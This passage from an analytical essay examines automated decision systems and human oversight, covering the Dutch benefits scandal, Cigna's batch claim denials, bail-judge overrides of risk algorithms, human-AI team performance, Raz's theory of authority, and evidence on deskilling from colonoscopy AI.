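These officials were the human check on the scores, but Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that they were not told why an application had scored high. An official who wanted to disagree could not point to a mistaken fact or an unfair inference, because she did not know which facts had counted. She had only whatever paperwork the parent, already under suspicion, could produce.

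The model also counted a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. The Dutch data protection authority ruled this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that in May 2018 the tax authority still held second-nationality data on about 1.4 million Dutch citizens, which it did not need for assessing benefits. In December 2021 the regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million. A careful official could hardly have corrected the discrimination one file at a time, because she saw only the parents the model had selected and could not compare them with the rest.

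Parents had to prove their entitlement to the money, often without knowing which document was missing. The tax authority applied an all-or-nothing rule. If a mother received €10,000 but could not prove that she had paid her own €200 share of the childcare bill, she could have to repay the full €10,000. An official who noticed that this was disproportionate could not easily reduce the debt, because the tax authority believed that the law required full repayment.

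The country's highest administrative court agreed for years, until it ruled in October 2019 that the authority could consider proportionality. Before then, a parent could show on appeal that she had made an innocent mistake and still lose.

In its December 2020 report on the scandal, *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee concluded that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It criticised ministers and the tax authority, as well as the parliament that had passed such harsh legislation and the administrative courts that had upheld the all-or-nothing rule for so long. By the committee's account, the scandal can hardly be blamed on a single official who trusted a score too much. Even if she had examined each file with an open mind, the repayment rule would still have ruined families over small mistakes.

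### Denials in bulk at Cigna

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) describes PxDx, a system that the American health insurer Cigna used to review claims. The software compared the diagnosis on a claim with the test or treatment that the patient had received. If the pair was not on Cigna's list of acceptable combinations, the software marked the claim for denial, and a company doctor signed off such denials in batches.

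Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors used this method to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that he and his colleagues could submit 50 denials in about ten seconds. That is too fast to read patients' medical records, so a doctor could at most have glanced at a list of names or codes.

Cigna's doctors had the authority to question a denial, but doing so meant opening the patient's file, which the process otherwise let them skip. Debby Day, a former Cigna doctor, told ProPublica in 2024 that managers had pressed her to handle cases faster and threatened to fire her. Cigna replied that it expects its doctors to review cases thoroughly and independently. Day's account concerns reviews outside PxDx, so it doesn't show that anyone set a target for the batch denials. A target was probably unnecessary,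 because denying 50 claims took less effort than examining one.

The patient then had to appeal, often over a bill of a few hundred dollars. According to ProPublica, Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to do so. If the system wrongly denied 1,000 claims and 5% of those patients appealed, even a perfect appeals process would leave 950 errors uncorrected. Many patients may have assumed that a doctor had reviewed their claim and refused it for a medical reason.

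Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and described PxDx as a simple way to speed up payment for common, relatively inexpensive tests and treatments. The review took place after treatment, so Cigna said it did not deny anyone care. That answers the charge that PxDx kept patients from seeing a doctor, but patients can still be billed for tests they have already had.

Cigna's better defence is that matching two codes may not need medical judgement. If the policy never covers a test for a certain diagnosis, a doctor who reads the whole file will still deny the claim. The defence fails for patients whose records would have justified the test, perhaps because their own doctor had entered the wrong code. It also doesn't explain why a doctor signed the denials. If no judgement was necessary, Cigna could have told patients that software had refused their claims under a fixed list. The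 signature suggested to patients and regulators that each denial was a medical decision.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). They argued, among other things, that their insurance plans promised a decision by a medical director. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others go ahead. Courts assume at that stage that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish how any doctor had handled an insurance claim.

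Australia's Robodebt scheme largely removed the human check on debt claims. Previously, staff had looked into mismatches between welfare and tax records and could contact employers before claiming a debt. An auditor could have discovered the missing check by asking who examined each case. At Cigna, an auditor would have found a qualified doctor's name on every denial and would have needed the time records to discover how little the doctor had done.

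### Was trust in technology only an excuse?

The British government explains the Horizon convictions differently. According to the technology news site DIGIT, it blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which kept postmasters from challenging Horizon effectively. The government added that changing the presumption that computers are reliable could not protect people from a party that misleads the court. On this account, the Post Office was defending its system and its prosecutions rather than trusting Horizon blindly, and the presumption gave it an argument.

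The evidence fits this explanation well for the people in charge. The inquiry found that employees of both companies knew about the false losses. In Australia, a royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned about the legality of income averaging before Robodebt began. Cigna saved money on every claim its doctors denied, so it had a reason to favor PxDx whether or not it believed it was accurate.

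The Dutch scandal fits this explanation best because many of its victims had no bad score from the model. In 2014, for example, an anti-fraud team suspected a childminding agency and stopped payments to about 300 families who used it, treating them as a group. These families faced the same demand for complete paperwork and the same threat of full repayment as those the model had flagged. The all-or-nothing rule would have been just as harsh if the tax authority had chosen families at random. The model affected which parents came under suspicion, and its use of nationality made that selection discriminatory, but it did not determine the size of their debts.

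But bad faith only partly explains the Post Office case. Keeping quiet about bugs worked only because judges, defence lawyers and often the postmasters' neighbours, who had no interest in protecting Horizon, accepted that the money was gone. Some may have believed that computers do not make such mistakes, while others had no evidence to dispute the figures. The legal presumption that the computer was working had the same effect on both, since even a judge who privately doubted Horizon had to start from it.

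A duty to prove reliability would have made concealment harder, though the government is right that no rule of evidence can stop a determined liar. Under the presumption, the Post Office could rely on Horizon's figures without calling anyone to vouch for the software. If it had needed a Fujitsu engineer to testify in each disputed case, the engineer would have had to disclose the bugs, lie under oath or refuse to appear. A defence lawyer could also have asked for the error records. Some convictions would probably have gone ahead anyway, as the Capture cases suggest, but the Post Office would have needed more people to help conceal the bugs.

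Comparing each case with the same case without a computer also shows what the technology contributed. Clerks with a printed list could have done the matching at Cigna, but hardly cheaply enough to make contesting hundreds of thousands of small claims worthwhile. A postmaster could have checked a paper ledger for the mistake herself, but with Horizon she often could not find it because it lay in software that only Fujitsu could inspect.

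In both cases, the harm could occur even if the person closest to the decision did not trust the machine. The postmaster who paid for a loss that never happened already doubted Horizon, and a Cigna doctor could submit a batch of denials without having any opinion of PxDx. The postmaster needed the Post Office to prove that its figures were right before it took her money, and a course on automation bias would have taught her nothing new.

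## Whether deferring to a more accurate system is a mistake

The postmaster had good reason to doubt Horizon, because she knew what had happened at her own counter. An official reading a risk score often has weaker grounds for doubt. The program may predict better than the official does, and she may have no information about the case that the program lacks. If so, she would make fewer errors by always following the program than by judging for herself, and critics of blind trust have to explain why doing so would be a mistake.

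An official who overrides a program's yes-or-no recommendations corrects more errors than she introduces only if the program is wrong in more than half of the cases she overrides. If it errs in 10% of all cases, she has to pick out cases in which it errs more than five times as often as usual. To do that, she needs information the program lacks or a better way of using the information it has.

### People against formulas

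Researchers have been comparing people's predictions with those of formulas for almost a century. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 offenders paroled from Illinois prisons. He took 21 facts about each offender, such as age and the nature of the crime, and counted how many pointed to success or failure on parole. Two prison psychiatrists also made predictions. Their predictions of success were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 76% for the count, but their predictions of failure were right only 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 69%. The psychiatrists also left many doubtful cases undecided, whereas the count produced a prediction for everyone.

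The American psychologist Paul Meehl collected such comparisons in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction, a person thinks about the facts and reaches a view, while in statistical prediction a formula or table combines them. Meehl found between 16 and 20 usable studies, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the person or better. Extracts in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* show that nearly all the studies concerned success in training, reoffending or recovery from serious mental illness, and that Meehl thought it too early for a strong generalisation.

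Meehl was less cautious forty years later. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, reviewed 136 studies of health and human behaviour. They counted a study as favouring one method if the gap in accuracy was at least as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct. Of the studies, 64 favoured the formula, 64 were roughly tied and 8 favoured the person. The full meta-analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues), found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average.

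In almost half the studies the person and the formula tied, so an official would have lost little accuracy by trusting her own judgement. Grove and Meehl count ties in the formula's favour because formulas usually cost less. That is a good reason for a budget holder to prefer the formula, but it doesn't show that the official judged badly. Their more telling finding is that in most of the studies the person had all the formula's information and more, and in none did the formula have more than the person. Extra information was therefore not enough to make people more accurate than the formula.

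A reason, according to Kuncel (2013), is that people are good at collecting information but less good at combining it. In one of Meehl's examples, skilled readers of social-work files rated several features of clients' first interviews, and a crude formula that combined their ratings predicted the clients' progress fairly well. The readers' own overall predictions from the same interviews were worthless. On this evidence, the housing official may contribute most by reading the employer's letter and recording what it says, so that a formula can use it.

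### Judges who override a risk score

Bail is a good test of deference because judges in many places are legally required to do little more than make a prediction. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) simulated what would happen if an algorithm chose which defendants to release. The algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people, or cut the jail population by 42% without increasing crime, while also reducing the share of African-American and Hispanic people in jail.

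These gains come from a simulation in which the algorithm's ranking determines who is released. In Dane County, where a real judge could ignore the risk score, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in decisions. Defenders of deference could reply that errors persisted because the judge still had discretion, but the two studies used different algorithms in different courts, so comparing them can't prove this.

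Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured what judges add when they override an algorithm, using 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of recommendations to detain one, or 18% overall.

A judge who overrides the algorithm may accept its ranking of defendants but want to release more people than its designers did. Angelova and colleagues therefore held the release rate fixed. If a judge released 83 of every 100 defendants, they compared the misconduct rate of that group with the rate for the 83 with the lowest risk scores. Misconduct meant missed court dates or new arrests. A judge who differed from the designers only in leniency would have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm.

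Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, which complicates the comparison. But the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. Angelova and colleagues used those judges' records to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved.

At the judges' actual release rates, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than a random number generator would have. The remaining 10% (about six of the 62) did better than the algorithm. The version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) has the same main findings.

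The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but they were no more experienced than the others and overrode the algorithm about as often. Both groups overrode it in similar cases, so Angelova and colleagues think the difference lay in how the judges used facts the algorithm ignored. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the others gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, and they became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after another defendant who had been released before trial was arrested for a serious violent crime.

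The case for deference looks strong for most of these judges, but they usually made up their minds before the hearing, based on a written report a few pages long. The hearing generally lasted under five minutes, and the judge typically asked the defendant nothing. Overrides might produce better results where officials talk to people and follow up on what they say, but the study doesn't cover any court where that happens.

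### People and AI together

Some early evidence cast doubt on whether a person and a program do better together than either does alone, even though some people may add useful knowledge. In a study that Meehl described, 14 counsellors predicted the first-year marks of 543 students. Counsellors who saw a formula's prediction before making their own tended to be less accurate than the formula, although the result was only borderline significant. The formula did help the weaker counsellors, who predicted as well as the good ones once they could use it.

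*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found a similar pattern in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did much better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = -0.23), where *g* is the gap between two averages in standard deviations. An agency that must by law have a person decide can therefore expect AI advice to improve decisions on average, but an agency free to choose would often have done better with the AI alone or the person alone.

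The result depended largely on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (-0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
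| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one cannot tell when the AI is wrong. This is plausible, and it is a problem for human oversight, because agencies have the most reason to buy a system for tasks at which it outperforms their staff.

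The results varied enormously between experiments, and laboratory tasks may not resemble work in a benefit office. In over 95% of the systems, the AI advised and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the work in advance. In those three, the combination did slightly better than either alone, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the approach remains nearly untested.

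All these experiments also predate current AI models. If newer models outperform people at more tasks, the pattern suggests that human intervention will more often make results worse. Better explanations might not prevent this. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together, and *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations did not make people measurably better at telling right advice from wrong.

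### Can a score have authority?

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave a well-known account of when people should follow a directive instead of their own view. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that one person normally has authority over another if the second will act better on the reasons that already apply to her by following the first person's directives than by deciding for herself. A patient who wants to get well has reason to take the right dose of a drug. If she is more likely to do so by following her doctor than by reading medical journals, the doctor's instruction has authority for her on that subject.

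Raz added that an authority's directive replaces the reasons it rests on. The patient should not weigh the prescription against her own theory of the drug, since the doctor has already considered the same things. If she followed the doctor only when she agreed, she would do no better than she does alone. The weaker bail judges illustrate his point. They weighed the algorithm's recommendation along with everything else, and they mostly made matters worse when they rejected it.

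A score of 0.72 does not have this kind of authority by itself, because it is not an instruction. The agency's managers turned it into one by deciding that a high score should produce the words "Recommend refusal". If the official owes obedience to anyone, it is to the managers, and only if they had good grounds for the cut-off. A well-tested score could still have the more modest role of replacing the official's own estimate of how likely a claim is to contain an error, because Raz's argument applies to beliefs as well as actions.

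The program's output can replace only the reasons that went into it. The employer's letter was not among the program's inputs, so the official must still weigh it herself. This is an attractive answer to the problem of blind trust because it specifies which part of her own thinking to give up. But she can follow it only if she knows what the program takes into account, and the Dutch benefits staff who received unexplained high scores did not know this.

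Raz also distinguished clear mistakes from large ones. Suppose someone adds up thirty numbers, exactly one of which has a decimal fraction, and gives a whole number as the total. The error may be tiny, but anyone can see it without redoing the sum, while a total that is wrong by thousands may look reasonable. An official could accept a program's authority and still reject a clear mistake, such as a score that treats a claimant as employed when the file contains a death certificate. She would keep the benefit of deferring because she would not be rechecking the program's reasoning.

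Authority of this kind also varies from person to person. The algorithm in Angelova's study would have authority over most of the judges, but not over the six or so who did better than it. Raz also recognised that deciding for oneself can sometimes matter more than deciding correctly, as in choosing a friend. An official has no such personal stake in a stranger's housing benefit, so if it matters that she decides for herself, the reason must lie in the claimant's interests or in the law.

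### What greater accuracy leaves out

A good decision depends on how much each outcome matters as well as how likely it is. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues use the example of an umbrella, whose value depends on how much it rains. To decide whether to carry one, a person needs a forecast and a view of how bad it is to get wet. The same is true of decisions about benefit claims. Suppose a program with an excellent record puts the chance that a claim is faulty at 70%, and the official thinks that refusing a valid claim does four times as much harm as paying a faulty one. She should pay whenever the chance that the claim is valid exceeds 20%. Here it is 30%, so she should pay, even though she fully accepts the prediction and the program recommends refusal.

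Accuracy can even be a misleading measure of the program. The software at the invented housing agency sorts 895 of 1,000 claims correctly, but paying every claim without checking would be correct for 950. The agency still uses the software to catch the 40 faulty claims. Measuring accuracy can't settle how many honest people the agency may put under suspicion to do so, because that is a question of fairness.

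The strength of this reply depends on what the law allows judges to consider. Angelova and colleagues chose bail because the judges they studied could lawfully consider only the risk of misconduct, whereas sentencing judges may pursue several aims. The Virginia judges were lenient towards young offenders, which would make them look like poor predictors in a study of reoffending even if they had predicted it well.

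Grove and Meehl rejected the common objection that a program which is right on average may be wrong about the individual. They imagine a patient who asks how often an operation succeeds, and whose doctor replies that she is unique and should not care about statistics. She would be right to object, because the success rate is the best guide she has. An official who ignores a program's score because every claimant is different makes the same mistake as the doctor.

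They accepted that choosing which group's statistics to use is a real problem. But even where the housing software is weak, as with self-employed claimants, the official has no reason to depart from its score unless she can judge such claims more accurately herself.

The better reason to depart from the formula is a fact that changes the case and that the formula could not use. Meehl's example was a professor whose habits gave him a 90% chance of going to the cinema that evening. Anyone who learned that he had just broken his leg would drop the prediction. The employer's letter may be this kind of fact, as were the past incidents that the Allegheny County software had missed. But people think they have found such facts more often than they have. The weaker bail judges presumably thought an out-of-state address was important, but it had very little predictive value.

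The program may also predict the wrong thing accurately. It learns from recorded outcomes, so a bail algorithm predicts arrests and missed hearings instead of crimes. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will be arrested more often for the same conduct. The housing software learns from claims that inspectors found faulty, so it will reproduce any tendency they had to inspect some groups more than others. An official who corrected for this would appear, in the agency's figures, to be making mistakes.

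Angelova and colleagues partly answer this objection for their own study. Their results were similar when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violent crime, so the judges were not simply concentrating on the misconduct they cared about most. But all of these measures come from the same police and courts, so switching between them would not reveal a bias they share.

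### Being considered by someone who must answer

Even if a system's predictions perfectly matched the purpose of the decision, deferring to it could still be a mistake, because a claimant may be owed consideration by a person who has to answer for the decision. Two women might each ask an agency to cancel a debt and send a letter explaining the overpayment. The agency wrongly refuses both, the first because an official read her letter and misjudged it, and the second because an official confirmed the software's recommendation without opening hers. Both women owe the same amount, but the first can ask why her letter was not enough and dispute the answer. The second can learn only how the software treats cases like hers, because nobody considered her particular case.

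The state is using its power over these women, and it is reasonable for them to expect an answer that concerns them. Meehl would have been unimpressed by this argument. In a later paper that Pollock summarises, he considered the complaint that formulas treat people as objects, and wrote that it is "a shabby excuse" to use a less accurate method merely because it feels warmer to the person using it. His argument has force. Suppose that personal consideration raised the rate of wrong decisions from 10% to 12%. Two more people in every hundred would suffer a wrong decision so that all hundred could have an official's attention, and those two might well have preferred the formula.

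But Meehl was defending formulas against people who wanted to make predictions by intuition, and a right to consideration need not include that. The official could accept the score as the best available estimate of the risk, read the claimant's letter, and explain why it did or did not change the outcome. The claimant would lose little accuracy and would have someone to argue with. Her interest in a hearing seriously conflicts with her interest in the right result only if reading the letter leads officials to make worse decisions, as private information did for most of the bail judges. In that case, how much error a hearing is worth depends on what she stands to lose, and a wrong answer about a small debt is easier to accept than one about a tumour.

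### A policy of deferring

The official can also exercise judgement by deciding in advance when to defer, as the doctor with the borderline scans did. She might look at tests of the housing software, find that it estimates the risk of error better than her office does, and decide to accept its estimates. She would still read what claimants send and depart from a recommendation when she found an important fact the software could not use. She might agree with the software in nearly every case, but where the law gives her a choice, she would still have to make it herself, as she does when she relies on an expert's report.

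A colleague who confirms everything out of habit could make the same decisions as the first official for a year. But if the agency announced that a fault had corrupted last month's tax data, she would reopen last month's files, because her reason for deferring no longer applied to them. The colleague would carry on as before, because he never had a reason for deferring. To tell them apart, one has to know what would make each of them stop deferring, which an agency's ordinary records rarely show.

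Judges' motives make it even harder to tell whether deferring is a mistake. Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommendations of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025) reports in *Who decides?* that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same, so the judges had learned nothing new about the defendant. Albright suggests that the recommendation reduced the consequences of a mistake for the judge, who could share the blame for it. The study provides some of the evidence about blame that the laboratory experiments could not.

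Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. The algorithm's record does not improve before an election, so respect for that record cannot explain the timing, even if a judge sincerely gives it as her reason for deferring.

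It can also be unclear who chose the policy of deferring to the system. *Risk Assessment as Policy*, an article on immigration detention in the United States, reports that officers almost never overrode their software's recommendation to release someone who would otherwise have been detained. It suggests that the officers may have lacked the independence to do so, and that an agency can use such recommendations to change its policy without announcing it. The managers who set up the software may have deliberately chosen to detain more people, while the officers who followed it may have exercised no judgement at all. Calling the result "considered deference" would then credit the officers with a decision that somebody else made and the public never had a chance to debate.

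Even a conscientious official may not know whether she should defer to the formula. Grove and Meehl say that nobody should claim to beat the formula without a track record, and that someone in the office could tally hits and misses over a few hundred cases. That is a sensible way to test the formula, but a few hundred cases may be too few to test a person. The judges in Angelova's study had more than 600 cases each on average, and the estimates were still too imprecise to identify the good judges reliably. A judge who believes she is in the top tenth may be right, but she would have trouble proving it, and if every judge believed the same, nine in ten would be wrong. When the task is purely prediction, it is safer for her to assume that she is not in the top tenth.

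## Loss of skill when judgement goes unused

Deferring to a better program may be sensible today and still cause harm that appears only years later. An official who seldom decides a case herself gets little practice, and she may gradually lose the ability to notice when the program goes wrong. Researchers call this decline deskilling. "Erosion of judgement" can refer to deskilling, or only to the fact that she isn't using her judgement now.

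The airline pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire warning still had the knowledge they failed to use. An official who still has the knowledge she needs might decide well again as soon as her agency hides the software's label, but that would not be enough for an official who has lost her skill. She might read every page with an open mind, and so exercise her judgement as public law requires, yet decide badly because she no longer knows what an unusual file looks like.

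To detect deskilling, researchers have to test people without the system, ideally before and after they start using it and alongside similar people who never use it. None of the studies of doctors described below does all of this.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about the control rooms of industrial plants, is the classic account of deskilling. Designers often regard human operators as unreliable, so they automate every task they can. The operator is left with the rest, usually watching the system and taking over when it fails. Failures tend to happen in unusual conditions, so taking over requires more skill than average. But after months or years of watching, a formerly experienced operator may have lost the skill she needs.

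Bainbridge argues that both physical and mental skills deteriorate without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. Operators lose this fine control when they don't use it. Their knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. This knowledge develops only through use and feedback, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute.

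The automated plants of Bainbridge's day still employed people who had once run the process by hand. She reported a concern that the plants depended on skills that later generations of operators could not be expected to have. The same concern applies to some of the best evidence for human review, since the Allegheny County hotline workers who resisted wrong scores had learned their job before the tool existed.

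Bainbridge also thought that monitoring could be an "impossible task". Managers install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then ask the operator to check those decisions. If the computer weighs more factors than the operator can, and does so faster, the operator cannot follow its working and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But managers installed the computer because they did not trust that judgement. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to intervene.

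The housing agency could create the same problem by paying the 865 unflagged claims automatically and sending its staff only the 135 flagged ones. A new official would never see an ordinary claim, so she would have little idea how often an honest person's income jumps from month to month and might find every irregularity suspicious.

Bainbridge argues from earlier research, not from an experiment of her own, and assumes that people became good at the work by doing it by hand. This is reasonable in a control room, where operators soon see whether an adjustment worked, but an official who refuses a claim may never learn whether the decision was right. Angelova and colleagues found that the bail judges who beat the algorithm were no more experienced than the rest, which suggests that years on the bench had taught judges little about predicting misconduct. People who gained little skill from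 practice have less to lose when they rely on software.

### Colonoscopies in Poland

Doctors who perform colonoscopies have a clearer measure of their performance. They pass a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and their detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

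Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, but it was active only on some days. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795) in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they performed without it (145 of 648) in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

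Other changes could still explain the fall in detection, because the study was observational and had no comparison group of centres that never adopted AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that the heavier schedule might have left the doctors tired or short of time. Budzyń and colleagues list the increase among the study's limitations. They had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which would have helped to test this explanation.

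The patients changed as well. The second group included more men, who have more adenomas, but was slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. Adjusting for age and sex hardly affected the result. Rates fell furthest at the two centres where they had started highest, possibly because they had been unusually high by chance and then returned to normal.

The examinations with AI also give a reason for doubt. After the introduction, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. If the doctors had merely lost skill that the AI could replace, their rate with AI should have been at least as high as before. A change in workload or patients would have lowered the rate both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues prefer the explanation that randomised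 trials exaggerate the benefit of AI because they compare it with doctors whose unaided performance has already suffered.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost skill. Osmani doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose their ability in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the study's title, describe one such change. A doctor who expects the AI to mark growths may focus less on searching each image and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. This becomes dangerous if the hospital does nothing to preserve the skills she needs when the AI is off or wrong. In a reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors reasonably called their study "hypothesis-generating".

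### Null results from Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no loss of skill in a trial at three Norwegian clinics. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Seven were inexperienced, with no more than 1,000 previous examinations. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more (a polyp may or may not be an adenoma), so the Norwegian percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

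| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegian doctors found about as many polyps after losing access to the AI as they had before getting it. But the AI hadn't helped them while they had it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been averse to using it, in which case they were unlikely to lose skill by relying on it. A real decline is also possible, since the trial's confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

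The two studies also tested the doctors at different times. In Poland, they were still using AI on some days and working without it on others, while in Norway they had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may therefore fade once people work unaided again. If so, a hospital could reverse the loss by removing its AI, but its doctors might still perform worse at first if the system failed suddenly.

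The studies may disagree partly because they counted different things. The Norwegian figures leave out polyps smaller than 5 mm, which AI is particularly good at finding. The Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination after AI was introduced as before. The results would be consistent if the Polish doctors had become worse mainly at finding small growths, though neither study was large enough to settle this.

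*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) also reported no decline over three years at a single Japanese centre. The study covered 4,712 examinations, half of them in rooms with AI. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates improved, and the others stayed about the same. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the result but noted that some of the researchers had helped to develop the AI. Ordinary practice over three years could also improve a doctor's technique enough to conceal a modest loss.

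A letter in the same journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), draws a more worrying conclusion from the Japanese data. Doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the examinations without AI. The letter suggests that AI may draw attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. That would be a lapse of attention while the AI is on, not a loss of skill, but it shows that a doctor's overall detection rate can stay the same while she gets worse at finding dangerous growths, the most important part of the job.

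Medical research outside colonoscopy has so far added little evidence about skill loss. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews research on AI and doctors' diagnoses and treats the Polish result as a signal from one study. It concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting any harm from reliance is. A single author chose the studies, so the review may have missed some. Results from doctors are also weak evidence about caseworkers, judges or lawyers, who interpret documents and weigh reasons more than they search moving images.

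### Pilots and office workers

In their reply to critics, Budzyń and his co-authors compare their findings with aviation and cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that too much automation has diminished pilots' manual skills. Manual flying involves continuous small corrections, much like the fine control that Bainbridge expected operators to lose, and pilots get no practice at these corrections when the autopilot makes them. Weighing an employer's letter is a different kind of skill, so aviation supports Bainbridge's argument about physical control much better than it supports a prediction about skill loss in benefit offices.

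*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work and collected their accounts of 936 tasks. For each task, respondents reported whether they had thought critically and whether activities such as analysing and evaluating ideas took more or less effort with AI. People who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while people who had more confidence in their own ability reported more. Respondents often described shifting from producing work themselves to checking and adapting the AI's output.

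These answers show what people believe about their own thinking. Lee and colleagues asked about signs of critical thinking because the thinking itself is hard to observe, even in oneself. They point out that a worker who uses an AI's text unedited may have considered it carefully and found nothing to change. People can also fail to notice that they are checking less, as the students in Skitka's flight simulator apparently did.

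The survey also can't establish that confidence in AI causes people to think less. Someone may trust AI with a routine email because it writes such emails well, and a routine email needs little critical thought. Less effort doesn't mean less ability, either. Lee and colleagues asked people about their current work and did not test anyone without AI, so their results concern judgement that people may not be exercising now. They are concerned that independent problem-solving could decline in the future, and measuring that would require testing the same people more than once.

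### Learners who never acquire the skill

Bainbridge's later generations of operators never had the skill. The research most directly relevant to them is on education. The OECD's latest *Digital Education Outlook* (2026) reviews this research and concludes that students can perform a task successfully with generative AI without learning how to do it. The OECD's *How to effectively use generative AI in education* (2026) explains that students need some "productive struggle" to consolidate what they learn. If a chatbot removes the struggle, they may finish faster and get better results but understand less.

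Tremolada's *Ai goes into the classroom and makes maths grades soar* describes an experiment, cited by the OECD, in which access to generative AI improved students' performance in maths by about 48%, but taking it away left them 17% worse. Anyone might do worse after losing help, so the drop is a sign of harm only if these students fell below others who had never had the AI. Digital Watch's *OECD says generative AI reshapes education with mixed results* similarly reports that general-purpose AI tools may improve students' written work without improving their exam results.

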